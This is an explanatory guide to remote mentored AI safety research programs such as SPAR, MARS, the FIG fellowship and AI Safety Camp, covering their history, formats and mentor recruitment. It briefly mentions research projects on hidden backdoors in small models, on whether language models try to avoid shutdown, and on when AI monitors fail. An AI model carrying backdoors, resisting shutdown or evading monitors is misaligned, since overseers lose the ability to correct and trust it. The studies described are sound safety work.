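# SPAR and Other Remote Mentored Research Programs in AI Safety: How They Are Run and How to Judge Them

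## What these programs are and how SPAR began

A remote mentored research program in AI safety pairs experienced researchers who offer projects with students and professionals who want research experience. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical work on the systems or through policy on how people build and use them. University student groups started one such program, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), in 2023. Kairos, a nonprofit that also supports those groups, now runs SPAR and calls it the largest research training program in the field (Kairos, 2026). SPAR is named for alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend, but it now also takes projects on policy, security and biosecurity.

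### The parts of a program

Each project starts with a mentor, a researcher who proposes it, picks the people for it and supervises them. The students or professionals who join are the mentees. According to SPAR, its mentees choose to spend 5 to 20 hours a week on a project for three months, usually alongside a degree or a job. Mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week. Everyone works remotely.

A central team advertises the projects, collects the applications, passes them to the mentors and handles the paperwork. Mentors choose their own mentees. According to the SPAR page for mentors, they write their own application questions, accept as many mentees as they like, and may turn everyone down.

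A round is one run of the program, from applications to final presentations. In the spring 2026 round, mentors applied between November 5 and December 5 and heard back on December 15. Mentees applied to specific projects between December 17 and January 14 and heard back in the first week of February. Research ran from February 16 to May 16 and ended with Demo Day, an online conference where the teams show their work. Much of the work of running such a program is matching mentors and mentees, since forming the teams took 103 days, compared with 89 days for research.

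SPAR is usually compared with MATS, a selective fellowship in which people do research full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in person in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer. At 40 hours a week, a fellow works 400 to 480 hours in total, against roughly 65 to 260 for a SPAR mentee. Fellows also receive a living stipend. For the autumn 2026 round, MATS (2026) announced $5,000 a month plus housing.

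Other part-time programs, such as MARS, the Future Impact Group fellowship and AI Safety Camp, arrange these parts differently.

### The gap the founders saw

University AI safety groups are student organizations that run reading groups, courses and projects on risks from AI. By 2023, many had adopted AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, as the template for bringing in new people. The groups had no equally standard next step for technically strong students who had finished the course.

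The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) argued in SPAR (2023), its report on the first round, that research was the best available next step, though not the only one. Many of the strongest students cared more about research than about anything else a safety group could offer. A project might produce something useful. It would also let students find out whether the work suited them, and the results would give some sign of who might do well in the field later.

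A commenter objected to that last claim, writing that evaluations of new researchers are noisy and that a bad result should not count for much. Good results are better evidence, the commenter added, but a student can get lucky or have collaborators who do most of the work. The commenter quoted the post's wording as "a very strong signal", but the actual wording is just "signal". The weaker wording seems right, because luck can greatly affect how a student does in a single semester on one project with a mentor they have never worked with before.

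Several groups had already tried running small research programs of their own. According to the Berkeley organizers, these groups repeatedly had too little organizer time and struggled to find qualified supervisors. The problem was worse for students at universities where nobody worked on AI safety. SPAR's *Information on being a mentor* (2024) explains that the program exists partly because many students had no relevant project to join at their own institution, while many research ideas remained unexplored.

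Berkeley's solution was to have one team handle proposals and applications for many campuses, so that each group wouldn't have to set up the same process. Pooling applicants would also let mentors set a higher bar, and it might attract researchers who had a project ready but no convenient way to find a team. The organizers said this depended on the application process selecting capable students and on administrators having the resources to help mentors with project management.

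Pooling saves organizers time, but it does less to ease the shortage of mentors, since a central office doesn't create any. The founders therefore also wanted to recruit less senior mentors. SERI MATS, as MATS was then known, was very selective about mentors, and well-established researchers led most of its groups. The Berkeley organizers thought that graduate students and some SERI MATS trainees could guide a team of undergraduates well if they had an exciting project. They also hoped that giving mentors full control over team size and selection would attract more senior people. Much of the plan therefore depended on the less senior mentors being good enough, which nobody could know in advance.

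### Stanford, Oxford and the Berkeley pilot

The design was partly second-hand. Stanford AI Alignment, the student group at Stanford, already had a Supervised Program in Alignment Research. Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher shared its materials with Berkeley, and BASIS drew on them heavily and took the name too. (The preposition drifted afterwards, from "in" to "on" in the autumn of 2023 and then to "for".)

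The other model came from Oxford, where a student group, OxAI Safety Hub, ran "Labs" in which students did research under an expert supervisor. By the summer of 2023, this had grown into a program in which teams of three to five, each supervised by a more senior researcher, worked part time or full time for 12 weeks toward a paper of the kind machine learning workshops publish (AI Safety Hub, 2023). The organizers lacked the funds to pay participants. By the time AI Safety Hub posted the results, workshops had accepted papers from three of the five teams. This is decent evidence that newcomers can finish a project in 12 weeks, though some of them worked full time and the organizers managed the projects themselves.

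The Oxford organizers helped assign project tasks, whereas BASIS, at Berkeley, left that to the mentors and spent little time on the projects once the semester was under way. Its organizers later admitted that this had left them poorly placed to notice which projects were going off track.

They had also started late, about a month before the semester. A few weeks before classes, they wrote to AI safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco, and 12 sent in proposals. One organizer had expected three to five projects. Students had roughly a week to apply, by January 25, and a second form went out to people outside the university. Mentors saw the Berkeley applicants first. The pilot had 38 participants, 21 of them from outside Berkeley.

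The project list published by the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (2023) shows how loosely the organizers defined a project. Erik Jenner, of UC Berkeley, offered a literature review. Marius Hobbhahn's team was to look for hidden backdoors in small models as part of an "auditing game". Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, an AI company, proposed open-source software work whose stated purpose was to build students' engineering skills. Four of the 12 supervisors were affiliated with SERI MATS, so from the start the founders were acting on their idea about less senior mentors.

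Much of the pilot still depended on the university. Berkeley participants could earn research credits through Stuart Russell, the group's faculty advisor. Anyone who hadn't taken an introductory safety course or the equivalent had to enroll in one that BASIS taught. The pilot also included a weekend retreat with the Stanford group and presentations at the end of the semester.

The organizers were candid about what went wrong. Most of the work fell on one person. They hadn't planned the application steps in detail, and emails between applicants and mentors took a lot of time. They hadn't applied for funding, partly because they had heard that similar student programs failed to get any, so they couldn't promptly reimburse teams for computing. A program with a dozen outside researchers would have had trouble running this way for long, though reading groups might have managed it for two semesters.

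### From three universities to Kairos

In autumn 2023, the groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran SPAR together and took students from around the world. The Berkeley group had run the spring pilot, so some later descriptions that credit all three groups as the original organizers are accurate only for the joint version.

SPAR ran across several universities with different calendars. Berkeley and Georgia Tech teach in semesters and Stanford in quarters, so the organizers held two waves of applications, the first timed to suit semester students and the second to suit quarter students. They reviewed proposals and applications on a rolling basis and told applicants to think of the waves as a way to coordinate more than as strict windows. Projects had to last at least three months and could go on longer if the team wanted.

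The first wave had 18 projects, most of them in alignment research. Gaurav Sett asked for more work on governance and engineering when he announced the second. SPAR was still a program for students at this point. Undergraduates and junior graduate students could take part, and senior graduate students, faculty and professionals could advise.

In 2024, SPAR announced that it was expanding beyond university students and that a small team outside the university groups had taken over running it (SPAR, 2024). Its website now described it as a volunteer program for "students and professionals", with an average of 5 to 15 hours of work a week. The summer round ran entirely online from June 14 to September 10.

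The two changes made sense together. Students graduate, and student organizers have exams at about the time when projects need attention. Once the mentors were spread across several organizations and the mentees across several countries, the organizers had little reason to stay at particular universities or to require that mentees be enrolled anywhere.

The small independent team ran SPAR only briefly before Kairos, founded in mid-2024, took it over later that year. In its launch post, Kairos described itself as the new home for two existing programs, SPAR and a scheme that paired organizers of university AI safety groups with more experienced mentors. The first SPAR round under Kairos was in spring 2025. Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR* (2024) lists November 25 as the deadline for mentor applications. This was SPAR's fifth round in about two years, run by its fourth set of organizers.

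The founders started SPAR because campus groups had nothing to offer students after the introductory course. Kairos now both helps campus groups recruit students and runs SPAR, which those students can join next. It has since grown SPAR a great deal, and expected well over 500 mentees in the autumn 2026 round.

### Who takes part now, and what they want from it

SPAR's mentees today range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. The autumn 2025 round had mentees in 55 countries, according to a profile by Kairos. Applicants usually need some relevant background, such as computer science, mathematics or biology for technical projects, or law, economics or international relations for policy projects. They don't need research experience, and many successful applicants have none, as SPAR noted when it opened the spring 2026 round.

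Mentors come from AI companies such as Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute, research organizations such as RAND and Apollo Research, and universities including Cambridge and MIT. Some take part in a personal capacity. SPAR typically asks mentors for research experience equal to that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS graduate, so it still accepts the less senior mentors its founders bet on.

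Mentees mostly want a way into AI safety research. They get practice, advice from someone already in the field, perhaps their name on a paper, and a chance to find out without a long commitment that they don't like research. One former mentee, quoted on SPAR's website, called it the "foot in the door" that people need when moving into research. Another, Greta, was offered an AI safety job at Google during the program and felt that SPAR had helped. It may well have, but SPAR chose which testimonials to publish, and someone who gets an offer from Google partway through a three-month program was probably already a strong candidate when she applied to SPAR.

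Mentors want help with their own research. A team of mentees can take on a project the mentor has no time to do alone, and the mentor gets some practice at managing people. Some mentors hire their mentees or keep working with them after the round ends. According to the summer 2024 announcement, mentors and mentees also each come away with a concrete piece of work to show future employers.

These aims are harder to reconcile when the mentee is new to research. Someone who has never run an experiment needs teaching before they can help much, and this takes up some of the few hours a week the mentor has set aside. A mentor who mainly wants results therefore has good reason to pick experienced applicants, who often need the program least. Kairos's own aim is to bring more capable people into the field, and a failed project can still serve that aim if the mentee stays.

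## Choosing a format: SPAR, MARS, the Future Impact Group and AI Safety Camp

An organizer's first decision is who may propose a project, because it limits most of the other decisions. Senior researchers usually have full-time jobs and can spare a few hours a week, so they supervise while the mentees do most of the work. Graduate students and people fresh from a training program have more time and can work inside the team every week, but they have less experience, so the team may have nobody much more experienced to turn to. The organizer also has to decide how many hours to ask for, whether people should meet in person at the start, and whether to pay anyone.

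SPAR, MARS, the Future Impact Group (FIG) fellowship and AI Safety Camp are all part-time, but they have made these choices differently from one another. MARS, the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers, belongs to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which is separate from the Oxford group that ran Labs. FIG's fellowship has many projects in governance and philosophy. AI Safety Camp forms small teams, each around a research lead who proposed the project. For its 2026 edition, the camp renamed this role "project lead" but kept the job much the same.

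| | SPAR | MARS | FIG fellowship | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Spring 2026 | MARS V, from July 2026 | Winter 2025 | 11th edition, January to April 2026 |
| Who proposes the project | Mentor | Mentor | Project lead | Research lead |
| What that person does | Supervises, 2–10 hours a week | Supervises, with about 10 hours in the first week and regular check-ins afterwards (2025 terms) | Supervises research associates | Leads the team and works in it, at least 10 hours a week |
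| Participants' hours per week | 5–20 | 8–15 or more | 8 or more | 10 |
| Length | 3 months | 1 week in person, then 8–10 weeks | 12 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Place | Remote | England, then remote | Remote-first | Remote |
| Pay for participants | None (2025 terms) | None, but travel and living costs covered for the first week | Possible from some project leads' organizations (2024 terms) | None promised; possible stipends in low-income countries |

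### Programs with a supervising mentor

In SPAR, MARS and the FIG fellowship, an experienced researcher proposes each project and supervises the people who work on it. SPAR gives mentors the most freedom to choose how much time they put in. It also helps mentors who need it to screen applicants and pay for compute, the computing time or model access that experiments require. A mentor who gives the minimum of two hours a week spends about 26 hours on a three-month project, while one who gives ten hours a week spends about 130, so mentees on different SPAR projects could have very different experiences.

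In 2025, SPAR told mentees to assume they would receive no pay. It set no official limit on how many projects one person could join, though an organizer would check in with anyone whose projects totaled more than 30 hours a week. Many teams continued after the three months, and a team could bring an unfinished project back to SPAR to find new members. SPAR described its spring 2026 round, which offered more than 130 projects, as the largest of any AI safety research fellowship up to then.

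MARS is much smaller and begins in person. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026), addressed to computer science students at Purdue University, promised more than 20 projects and a "sprint week" in England in July, after which the teams would continue remotely. MARS doesn't pay participants, but the hub offered to cover airfare, lodging, meals, visa costs and any compute needed for that week.

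Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told mathematics students at Oxford that the week-long sprint would take place in Oxford, but a few days later Purdue's students read that it would take place in Cambridge. Both may be right, because *MARS V* (2026), a third-party listing by the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, gives two possible weeks, July 13–19 and July 20–26. It also lists two to four weeks of preparation before the sprint and 8 to 10 weeks of part-time work after it. Each team, usually two to four people, was to have at least $2,000 for compute and its own research manager, a staff member who helps keep the project on course.

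The in-person week used to restrict who could take part more than it does now. For the round that began in January 2025, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0* offered participants £100 toward travel and described the program as mainly for people based in the UK, though others could apply if they could get to Cambridge and attend meetings in European time zones. Eighteen months later, the hub was recruiting in Indiana and paying for flights. Paying for flights opens the program to people who couldn't otherwise afford the trip, but it makes each extra participant considerably more expensive. With several hundred mentees, SPAR would need a large travel budget to do the same. Free travel also doesn't help people who can't get a week off work.

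In return, the team gets a lot of the mentor's attention when the project is easiest to change. In 2025, Cambridge AI Safety Hub expected MARS mentors to spend about 10 hours on the project in the first week, then check in every week or two. A SPAR mentor on the minimum commitment would take five weeks to give as much time. MARS mentors could work virtually, but the hub said it might prefer those who could come to Cambridge. In its *MARS 4.0 Mentor Application*, the hub asked mentors to guide a small team on a focused project of their choosing. SPAR mentors also choose their own topics.

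FIG's mentees are called research associates, and the role looks more like a junior research job. Future Impact Group's *Our Fellowship* gives a spring 2025 timetable in which FIG staff and the project lead both interview the applicants they have selected. Projects in that round included proposals for how the US executive branch should regulate AI, measurements of AI's economic effects, surveys of expert opinion on whether AI systems could be sentient, and work in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Others were technical, including machine learning experiments guided by philosophical questions.

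The project leads in an earlier round came from organizations such as Google DeepMind, the research institute GovAI and METR, which evaluates AI models. According to the Future Impact Group, participants had written blog posts for think tanks, co-authored papers and drafted confidential policy memos for meetings with cloud computing companies. A confidential memo may be what the project lead needs, but the associate who wrote it can't show it to an employer. Anyone who joins mainly to build a record of published work should first ask whether the work will be confidential.

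FIG asked for 5 to 10 hours a week in spring 2025. The listing *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship* gives 8 or more for the winter, but its text was AI-generated, so the figure should be treated with some caution. FIG treats the 12 weeks more as a starting period than as a deadline. In Future Impact Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written before the 2025 rounds, the organizers expected most successful collaborations to continue until the project was finished and could offer limited funding for especially promising ones. Some project leads' organizations, including METR, might also pay their associates.

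The minimum total commitment differs considerably between programs. It is 65 hours for SPAR, 96 for a FIG associate and 140 for an AI Safety Camp team member. Someone in MARS on 8 hours a week does at least 64 hours remotely, plus the sprint week and any preparation. None of this is much time for research, and a person who is new to the tools could spend the first 30 hours learning to use them.

### How AI Safety Camp came to resemble SPAR

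AI Safety Camp used to form teams first and look for mentors later, if at all, according to its program coordinator's reply to the essay *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. At the first camp, people who already knew the field well submitted proposals and formed teams around a topic. Later camps admitted people who had thought less about which problems to work on. Once a team had chosen a topic, the organizers mostly gave it a list of willing mentors to contact, and at most a few teams per camp found a mentor who suited the project.

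From AI Safety Camp's sixth edition, mentors chose the research problems and people applied to work on them. By the 2024 edition, research leads were reviewing the applications. In the 2026 edition, a lead proposed a project, AI Safety Camp helped improve the plan, and the lead then chose the team. Most of this is similar to how mentors work in SPAR.

The interviews for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* took place too early to include anyone from the new format, so they describe camps whose teams had mostly chosen their own topics. Its author was surprised by how little the mentors had mattered and called their contribution "not pointless, but not crucial." Most mentors didn't "really put in the hours", and in those cases the participants made the decisions while the mentor gave occasional advice and proofread the final report.

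The participants needed a teacher less than most newcomers would. Many had already spent one to three years thinking about alignment, and they tended to have good machine learning skills but little research experience. They valued working in a group on something that excited them, with some structure to keep them going. After the interviews, the author attributed 35 percent of the camp's value to helping people find out whether the work suited them, 30 percent to helping them show their ability to employers, which the author had expected to be the main benefit, and only 15 percent to the research itself. These percentages are one person's impressions, but the coordinator thought the relative weights were about right for the first five editions. He added that the connections people made had also mattered a lot for some careers, and that he didn't know how to weight those separately.

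The coordinator broadly accepted the essay's account of the camp, and his history of the format partly explains why the mentors had added so little. A researcher who hears from a team after it has picked its topic has no particular reason to care about the project and may not know much about it. Letting mentors choose the problems was supposed to fix this. Early results were mixed. About three mentors were a little negative about the new arrangement, and three others were somewhat to very positive. At least half of the teams also explored angles that their mentors hadn't planned for.

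*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* also raised a harder objection to closer supervision, suggesting that a mentor and a team might produce as much research in total by working on separate topics as by working together. The coordinator replied that this was definitely true over the five months of that year's virtual edition, but he was very unsure whether it would hold over the following decades. Overall, he thought the mentors' current involvement was somewhat more likely to increase total output than to reduce it, compared with having them give quick feedback on a proposal and a draft. He also thought it made results that change the direction of the field less likely.

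I would not build a program on these interviews alone.

The essay doesn't give the number of people interviewed, and they had all chosen to join a camp that mostly left teams to themselves. The interviews are better evidence about mentors who join a project late than about mentors who wrote it. The point about hours probably still applies to SPAR, where a mentor with two hours a week and several mentees could easily become the same sort of occasional adviser.

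The participants cared less about meeting in person than the author had expected. Most thought they would prefer the remote version, although they hadn't tried both. The author considered this a strong point in favor of remote work because it is also cheaper and easier to arrange. The coordinator guessed that conceptual research might still go better at a retreat, where people can chat and draw on flip charts. Neither view is much help to an organizer judging MARS, which requires only one week in person and is otherwise remote.

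### What still separates the camp from SPAR

AI Safety Camp accepts less experienced people as leads than SPAR typically does. One year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organization, or a completed training program is enough to lead a research project. The training program can be AI Safety Camp itself, so someone can join a team one January and lead another the next. A MATS graduate could qualify as a lead for either program.

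Leads also do more of the work. AI Safety Camp requires them to commit at least 10 hours a week, which is the top of SPAR's usual range for mentors. In the 2024 edition, the camp expected the lead to contribute to the research like the rest of the team, track milestones and choose a new direction when the plan failed. A separate team coordinator scheduled meetings and checked on people's tasks. The camp's proposal template now leaves support roles like this to the lead, who is ultimately responsible if the person in the role doesn't do the job. The camp says teams normally have three to five people, including the lead.

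The minimum for AI Safety Camp team members was 5 hours a week in 2024. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists a minimum of 10 hours for 2026, the same as for leads. Because leads have the same minimum hours and may have only a year or two more experience, they are closer to colleagues than supervisors.

This affects who does the teaching. AI Safety Camp's proposal template asks leads which necessary skills they lack and will need a teammate to bring, while at SPAR the mentor's guidance is part of what the program offers. The camp's coordinator wrote in his reply to the interviews that it had never aimed to educate people, who studied on their own and worked on their own initiative. More recently, its organizers have called it primarily a "learning-by-doing training program". The two descriptions are broadly compatible, since people learn at the camp, but mostly from the project and each other.

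Both programs accept a wide range of topics. For spring 2026, SPAR invited any project related to making advanced AI go well, from technical safety and policy to the welfare of AI systems. AI Safety Camp goes further by accepting activism and media work. Its 11th edition included a YouTube channel about losing control of AI and a search for organizers to join Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence. It also listed a simulation of markets in permits for computing power and a study of when simple monitors of AI models fail. Leads of the camp's projects to stop harmful AI development don't need a research background, but they must have overseen similar work or have a solid plan to recruit people who have.

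Some of the camp's projects rest on assumptions that contradict each other. Its organizers acknowledged that some people think alignment is fairly easy and others think it is impossible, and they told applicants to judge the projects for themselves. A newcomer may find that hard. But a program that accepted only projects its organizers agreed with would depend heavily on the organizers being right.

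AI Safety Camp gives new leads a lot of help before they recruit anyone. For the 2026 edition, it guaranteed every lead who applied on time at least one call about the proposal, and it judged the revised version instead of the first draft. The organizers asked how the project would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might cause and whether the lead would see it through. They would reject a project they expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety. AI Safety Camp reports that one organizer gave feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19.

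Pay for leads has become less certain. Leads in the 2025 edition could apply to AI Safety Camp for a stipend of $1,500 for the whole program. When the organizers invited proposals for 2026, they had no money for stipends and expected any later grant to cover only participants in low-income countries. A 2026 lead was therefore committing to at least 140 hours of work with no promise of payment.

### Which format suits which aim

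SPAR is the easiest program to recommend to someone trying research for the first time. It requires no research experience, and five hours a week is manageable for most students and many people with jobs. Someone who finds they dislike research will have given up only some evenings. FIG is a better choice for someone interested in policy or philosophy who can manage the longer hours. MARS requires a bigger commitment at the start, but its opening week may suit people who find it hard to begin a project alone. AI Safety Camp can also work well for newcomers, particularly those with skills in law, campaigning or video, but they should look closely at the lead's experience and ask who will help when the team gets stuck.

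A researcher who wants help with an existing agenda should use a format where mentors write the projects and choose their mentees. SPAR, MARS and FIG all work this way, and the choice among them depends mostly on the kind of project. FIG is the most obvious fit for a policy memo or a philosophical paper. MARS suits a technical project that needs several decisions in its first few days, if the mentor can set aside the time. SPAR's flexible hours make it attractive to busy researchers, but a mentor who gives only two hours a week should choose a project that mentees can run largely on their own.

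AI Safety Camp is the natural choice for someone who has a new idea and needs a team. It accepts project leads who are too junior to mentor in most SPAR projects, helps them plan the project and finds them collaborators. It's a poor choice for someone who wants to hand the idea over, because the lead has to do as much work as anyone. An organizer who copies this format should check proposals more carefully than SPAR's format might require, since a junior lead and team could work for three months before anybody notices that the idea was bad.

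## Recruiting mentors

Mentors write the projects in most of these programs, so organizers have nothing to advertise to mentees until enough mentors have signed up. The Berkeley organizers found the 12 mentors for their 2023 pilot by emailing nearby researchers. Three were from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, three from the research nonprofit FAR AI, and one each from Anthropic and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The other four were SERI MATS trainees whose home institutions were in Europe. Organizers in few other cities could have recruited such a group by emailing local researchers. With remote supervision, mentors no longer had to be local, and SPAR has recruited them through open calls for several years.

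### How the bar has moved

In 2024, SPAR told prospective mentors that there was no application process and that it would host and promote every proposal by default. It would write privately to anyone whose project fell outside its guidelines. It was looking for graduate students and academics in computer science or the social sciences, technical staff at AI companies, and policy researchers in government, nonprofits and think tanks, but would also consider anyone else who was visibly qualified to lead the project they proposed.

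Mentors had to commit at least one hour a week, or about 13 hours over three months. They could act as consultants and let the students manage the project. This policy was reasonable for a small volunteer team that mostly needed more projects, but mentees had to judge for themselves which mentors were good, which is hard for newcomers.

The minimum time commitment doubled after Kairos took over. For spring 2025, Kairos expected most mentors to spend 2 to 12 hours a week, depending on how many mentees they took and how closely they supervised them. For autumn 2025, SPAR (2025) gave a range of 2 to 15 hours, required no mentoring experience, and promised guidance to new mentors. Both calls welcomed graduate students without specifying how far along they should be. For spring 2026, SPAR (2025) raised the expected experience to the current benchmark, that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS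 participant, and cut the top of the range to 10 hours.

That looks like a higher bar, but when SPAR announced its spring 2026 round, which had about 50 percent more projects than the previous one, it said it hadn't changed its admission bar for mentors. Both statements can be true if most of the mentors it accepted in autumn 2025 already had that much experience and SPAR only started saying so afterwards. Some of the growth also came from a wider scope, since biosecurity was new in spring 2026 and supplied 11 projects, perhaps a quarter of the increase. The announcement doesn't include the number of proposals SPAR turned down. A program that grows this fast should publish how many proposals it received and accepted, so that outsiders can at least see whether it has begun accepting a larger share.

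The projects a mentor may propose also depend on their seniority. According to SPAR, a senior graduate student, postdoc, faculty member or professional at an AI lab can suggest any project within its focus areas. A junior graduate student or MATS participant must stay close to their current research. Anyone else needs credentials that make it very clear they can lead the project, and undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional circumstances.

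The rule for MATS participants makes sense, though it may seem strict given that SPAR uses their experience as its benchmark. A few months of full-time work on one problem can make someone quite good at that problem while revealing little about their judgement on others. SPAR also told mentors in 2025 that it adjusted the rigor it expected of a proposal to the mentor's experience. It didn't say in which direction, but presumably a second-year student has to explain more than a professor does.

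### Where mentors come from now

The spring 2026 mentors came from a much wider range of organizations than the pilot's 12 mentors did. They included people from Google DeepMind, RAND, the UK government, several universities and MATS itself. Others came from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks; the American Enterprise Institute, a policy research organization; SecureBio, which works on preventing biological catastrophes; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

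Some mentors take part in a personal capacity, so a mentee on a project led by someone at Google DeepMind shouldn't assume that the company has approved the research or will provide computing power, unreleased models or a job interview. SPAR doesn't say how many mentors come from each organization, so a list of well-known organizations is poor evidence about the typical mentor.

Recruiting also means persuading past mentors to return. Kairos' 2026 job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, lists duties that include cultivating relationships with researchers at leading labs, finding new mentors and making sure existing ones have a good experience. Returning mentors should be especially valuable to a program this size because they know the process and the organizers already have reports from their previous mentees.

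### What mentors get

SPAR mainly offers mentors other people's time. According to SPAR, a project can receive between 5 and 100 hours of work a week from everyone involved. For example, a mentor who spends five hours a week supervising four mentees, each working ten hours, would get 40 hours of help. In the first few weeks, though, the mentor might get more done alone.

Mentors also get practice in managing research, while SPAR does the administrative work. Projects can apply for grants of up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing and access to AI models. SPAR offered money for computing in earlier rounds too, but did not advertise as high a figure.

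Busy researchers probably value full control over which mentees they admit as much as the money. Mentors can also run a project with one mentee, share a project with another mentor, or run several projects if they have time. Mentors who propose a project have no obligations until they accept a mentee.

This makes it easy to propose a project, which helps recruitment, but applicants may spend an evening applying to a project that never runs. Mentors may also have more reading to do than they expected. SPAR told later applicants that in autumn 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. At three minutes each, 249 applications take more than 12 hours to read, which is about six weeks' work at the minimum commitment. An organizer should warn well-known mentors about this before applications open.

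SPAR does not appear to pay its mentors. Late in 2025, it said it gave mentors and mentees no funding except money for computing. The $30,000 grants are for research expenses rather than pay. Kairos listed stipends for mentors, mentees or both among the ideas a new head of SPAR might pursue. Kairos (2026) later announced $50 million in new funding and said it would hire more SPAR staff and put less effort into keeping costs such as computing low, but it did not mention paying mentors.

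A small stipend probably won't sway a salaried researcher at an AI company who is deciding whether to mentor. It could matter a great deal to a graduate student, since ten hours a week for three months would otherwise be about 130 hours of unpaid work. If Kairos can afford stipends for only some mentors, it should start with students and independent researchers.

Mentors at MATS seem to enjoy mentoring, though less than participants enjoy the program. After the winter 2023–24 program, participants rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.2 out of 10 on average, and mentors at 8.2. The net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, was +74 for participants and +37 for mentors. These figures can't be applied directly to a part-time program like SPAR, but if mentors are noticeably less keen than participants even at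 MATS, SPAR can't take its own mentors' goodwill for granted.

### Do graduate students make good mentors?

The best argument for the founders' choice to recruit graduate students and SERI MATS trainees as mentors is that there are a limited number of senior AI safety researchers. Most of them already have many other people asking for their time, and Kairos reports more than 130 mentors in a SPAR round. If a quarter of MATS's 120 fellows from summer 2026 agreed to mentor afterwards, those 30 could fill more than a fifth of the mentor places in a round.

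Graduate students may also have more hours to give, as AI Safety Camp expects of its fairly junior leads. But PhD students have theses to finish, and SPAR gives the same range of hours for every mentor, so it's hard to tell whether its junior mentors spend more time on their projects. A mentor who still writes code every day can help a mentee fix a broken experiment, and probably remembers what confused them a year or two ago.

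Mentors' judgement is a bigger worry. MATS uses "taste" to mean good judgement about the direction and strategy of research, including which steps to take first, which assumptions to question and when to give up on a line of work. An excellent programmer may have little of it. On a three-month project, a poor choice in the first week can use up half the time before anyone admits the mistake, and new mentees are unlikely to overrule their mentor.

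Junior mentors also usually know fewer people. A graduate student can keep working with a mentee after the round but generally can't hire them, and a reference from an unknown student may count for little with an employer. This matters more for mentees who joined mainly to find a job than for those who want to find out whether they like research.

The pilot provides a little evidence. The Berkeley organizers gave an incomplete list of three public write-ups from it. A team led by Leon Lang, a SERI MATS trainee from the University of Amsterdam, tested whether language models try to avoid being shut down in written scenarios. Erik Jenner and colleagues compared methods for analyzing neural networks. Kellin Pelrine of FAR AI and colleagues wrote a paper on detecting misinformation, which was accepted by a student workshop at ACL, a large conference on language processing. SERI MATS trainees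 led about a third of the projects and one of the three write-ups. That is consistent with junior mentors doing about as well as the others, but three papers from an incomplete list are far too few to settle the question.

A junior mentor's contacts can improve quickly, as Marius Hobbhahn's career shows. When he supervised his team in spring 2023, he was affiliated with SERI MATS and a Max Planck research school. By the time the organizers wrote up the round, he was at Apollo Research, which now supplies mentors to SPAR. His case is hardly typical, but a mentee who works with an able graduate student may know someone influential within a year or two.

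The founders' claim seems right for narrow projects close to the mentor's own research, which is roughly what SPAR's rule for junior mentors allows. It is weaker for open-ended projects, where most of the difficulty is in choosing the question. Some senior mentors will also be worse at mentoring than a good student, especially if they only have time for occasional advice, like many mentors at the early AI Safety Camps.

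SPAR could test the claim properly. It already requires midterm and final reports, according to its 2025 listing, *Mentor*. Organizers could compare the projects of junior and senior mentors on whether the team finished, how mentees rated the supervision and what the mentees did a year later. They would need to adjust for the strength of applicants, because high-profile mentors usually attract more of them and can choose stronger ones, which would make senior mentors look better than they are.

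A less demanding remedy is to pair mentors. SPAR allows people to run a project together, so a graduate student could handle the weekly supervision while a senior researcher spends an hour or so criticizing the plan at the start and looks at the results halfway through. The senior researcher would supply some of the judgement and contacts, and would spend far less time than if they ran the whole project.

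### Research managers for newer mentors

Kairos plans to hire dedicated research managers to support newer or less experienced mentors, as part of a larger overhaul of SPAR's support for mentors and mentees. MARS already has research managers, and MATS moved to research management in its winter 2023–24 program, which had 63 participants.

Kairos' 2026 job advertisement, *SPAR Research Manager*, describes a manager who would check in regularly with mentors during the round and help them scope projects and deal with difficulties involving mentees. The manager would also talk briefly one-on-one with mentees and follow up when midterm feedback revealed a problem.

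This should help a mentor who knows the subject but has never managed anyone. It will do less for one with poor research judgement. Kairos wants applicants who are organized, good with people and familiar enough with AI safety to talk usefully with mentors, but it doesn't list research experience among its requirements. A manager without that experience can notice that a team has stopped meeting, but may not notice that it is running a pointless experiment. They could still introduce mentees to researchers whom a junior mentor doesn't know, because the job involves regular contact with mentors across the program.

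The number of mentors also limits how much support each one can get. Kairos expected the new head of SPAR to manage two or more people within a year. If two of them were research managers and split 130 mentors evenly, each would have 65, and one half-hour call with each mentor would take a manager more than 32 hours. Kairos is therefore right to give newer mentors priority, since someone who has run three successful projects can probably manage with an occasional message.

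### Spotting a weak mentor early

An organizer can catch some weak mentors before admitting any mentees by checking whether the hours they offer are enough for the number of mentees they want. SPAR asks mentors to commit to a level of involvement in their proposals and advises them not to take more mentees than they can properly supervise. It generally expects a weekly team meeting and a meeting with each mentee every week or two. With six mentees, a one-hour team meeting every week and a half-hour meeting with each person every two weeks take two and a half hours a week, not counting any reading, so a mentor who offers only two hours a week hasn't planned enough time.

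An organizer will learn more about a potential mentor from a short call than from a list of publications. The organizer can ask what the mentees will do in the first two weeks and what result would make the mentor change the plan. A capable mentor should have at least a rough answer to both. If the candidate has mentored before, the organizer should also speak to a former mentee, preferably one the candidate didn't suggest.

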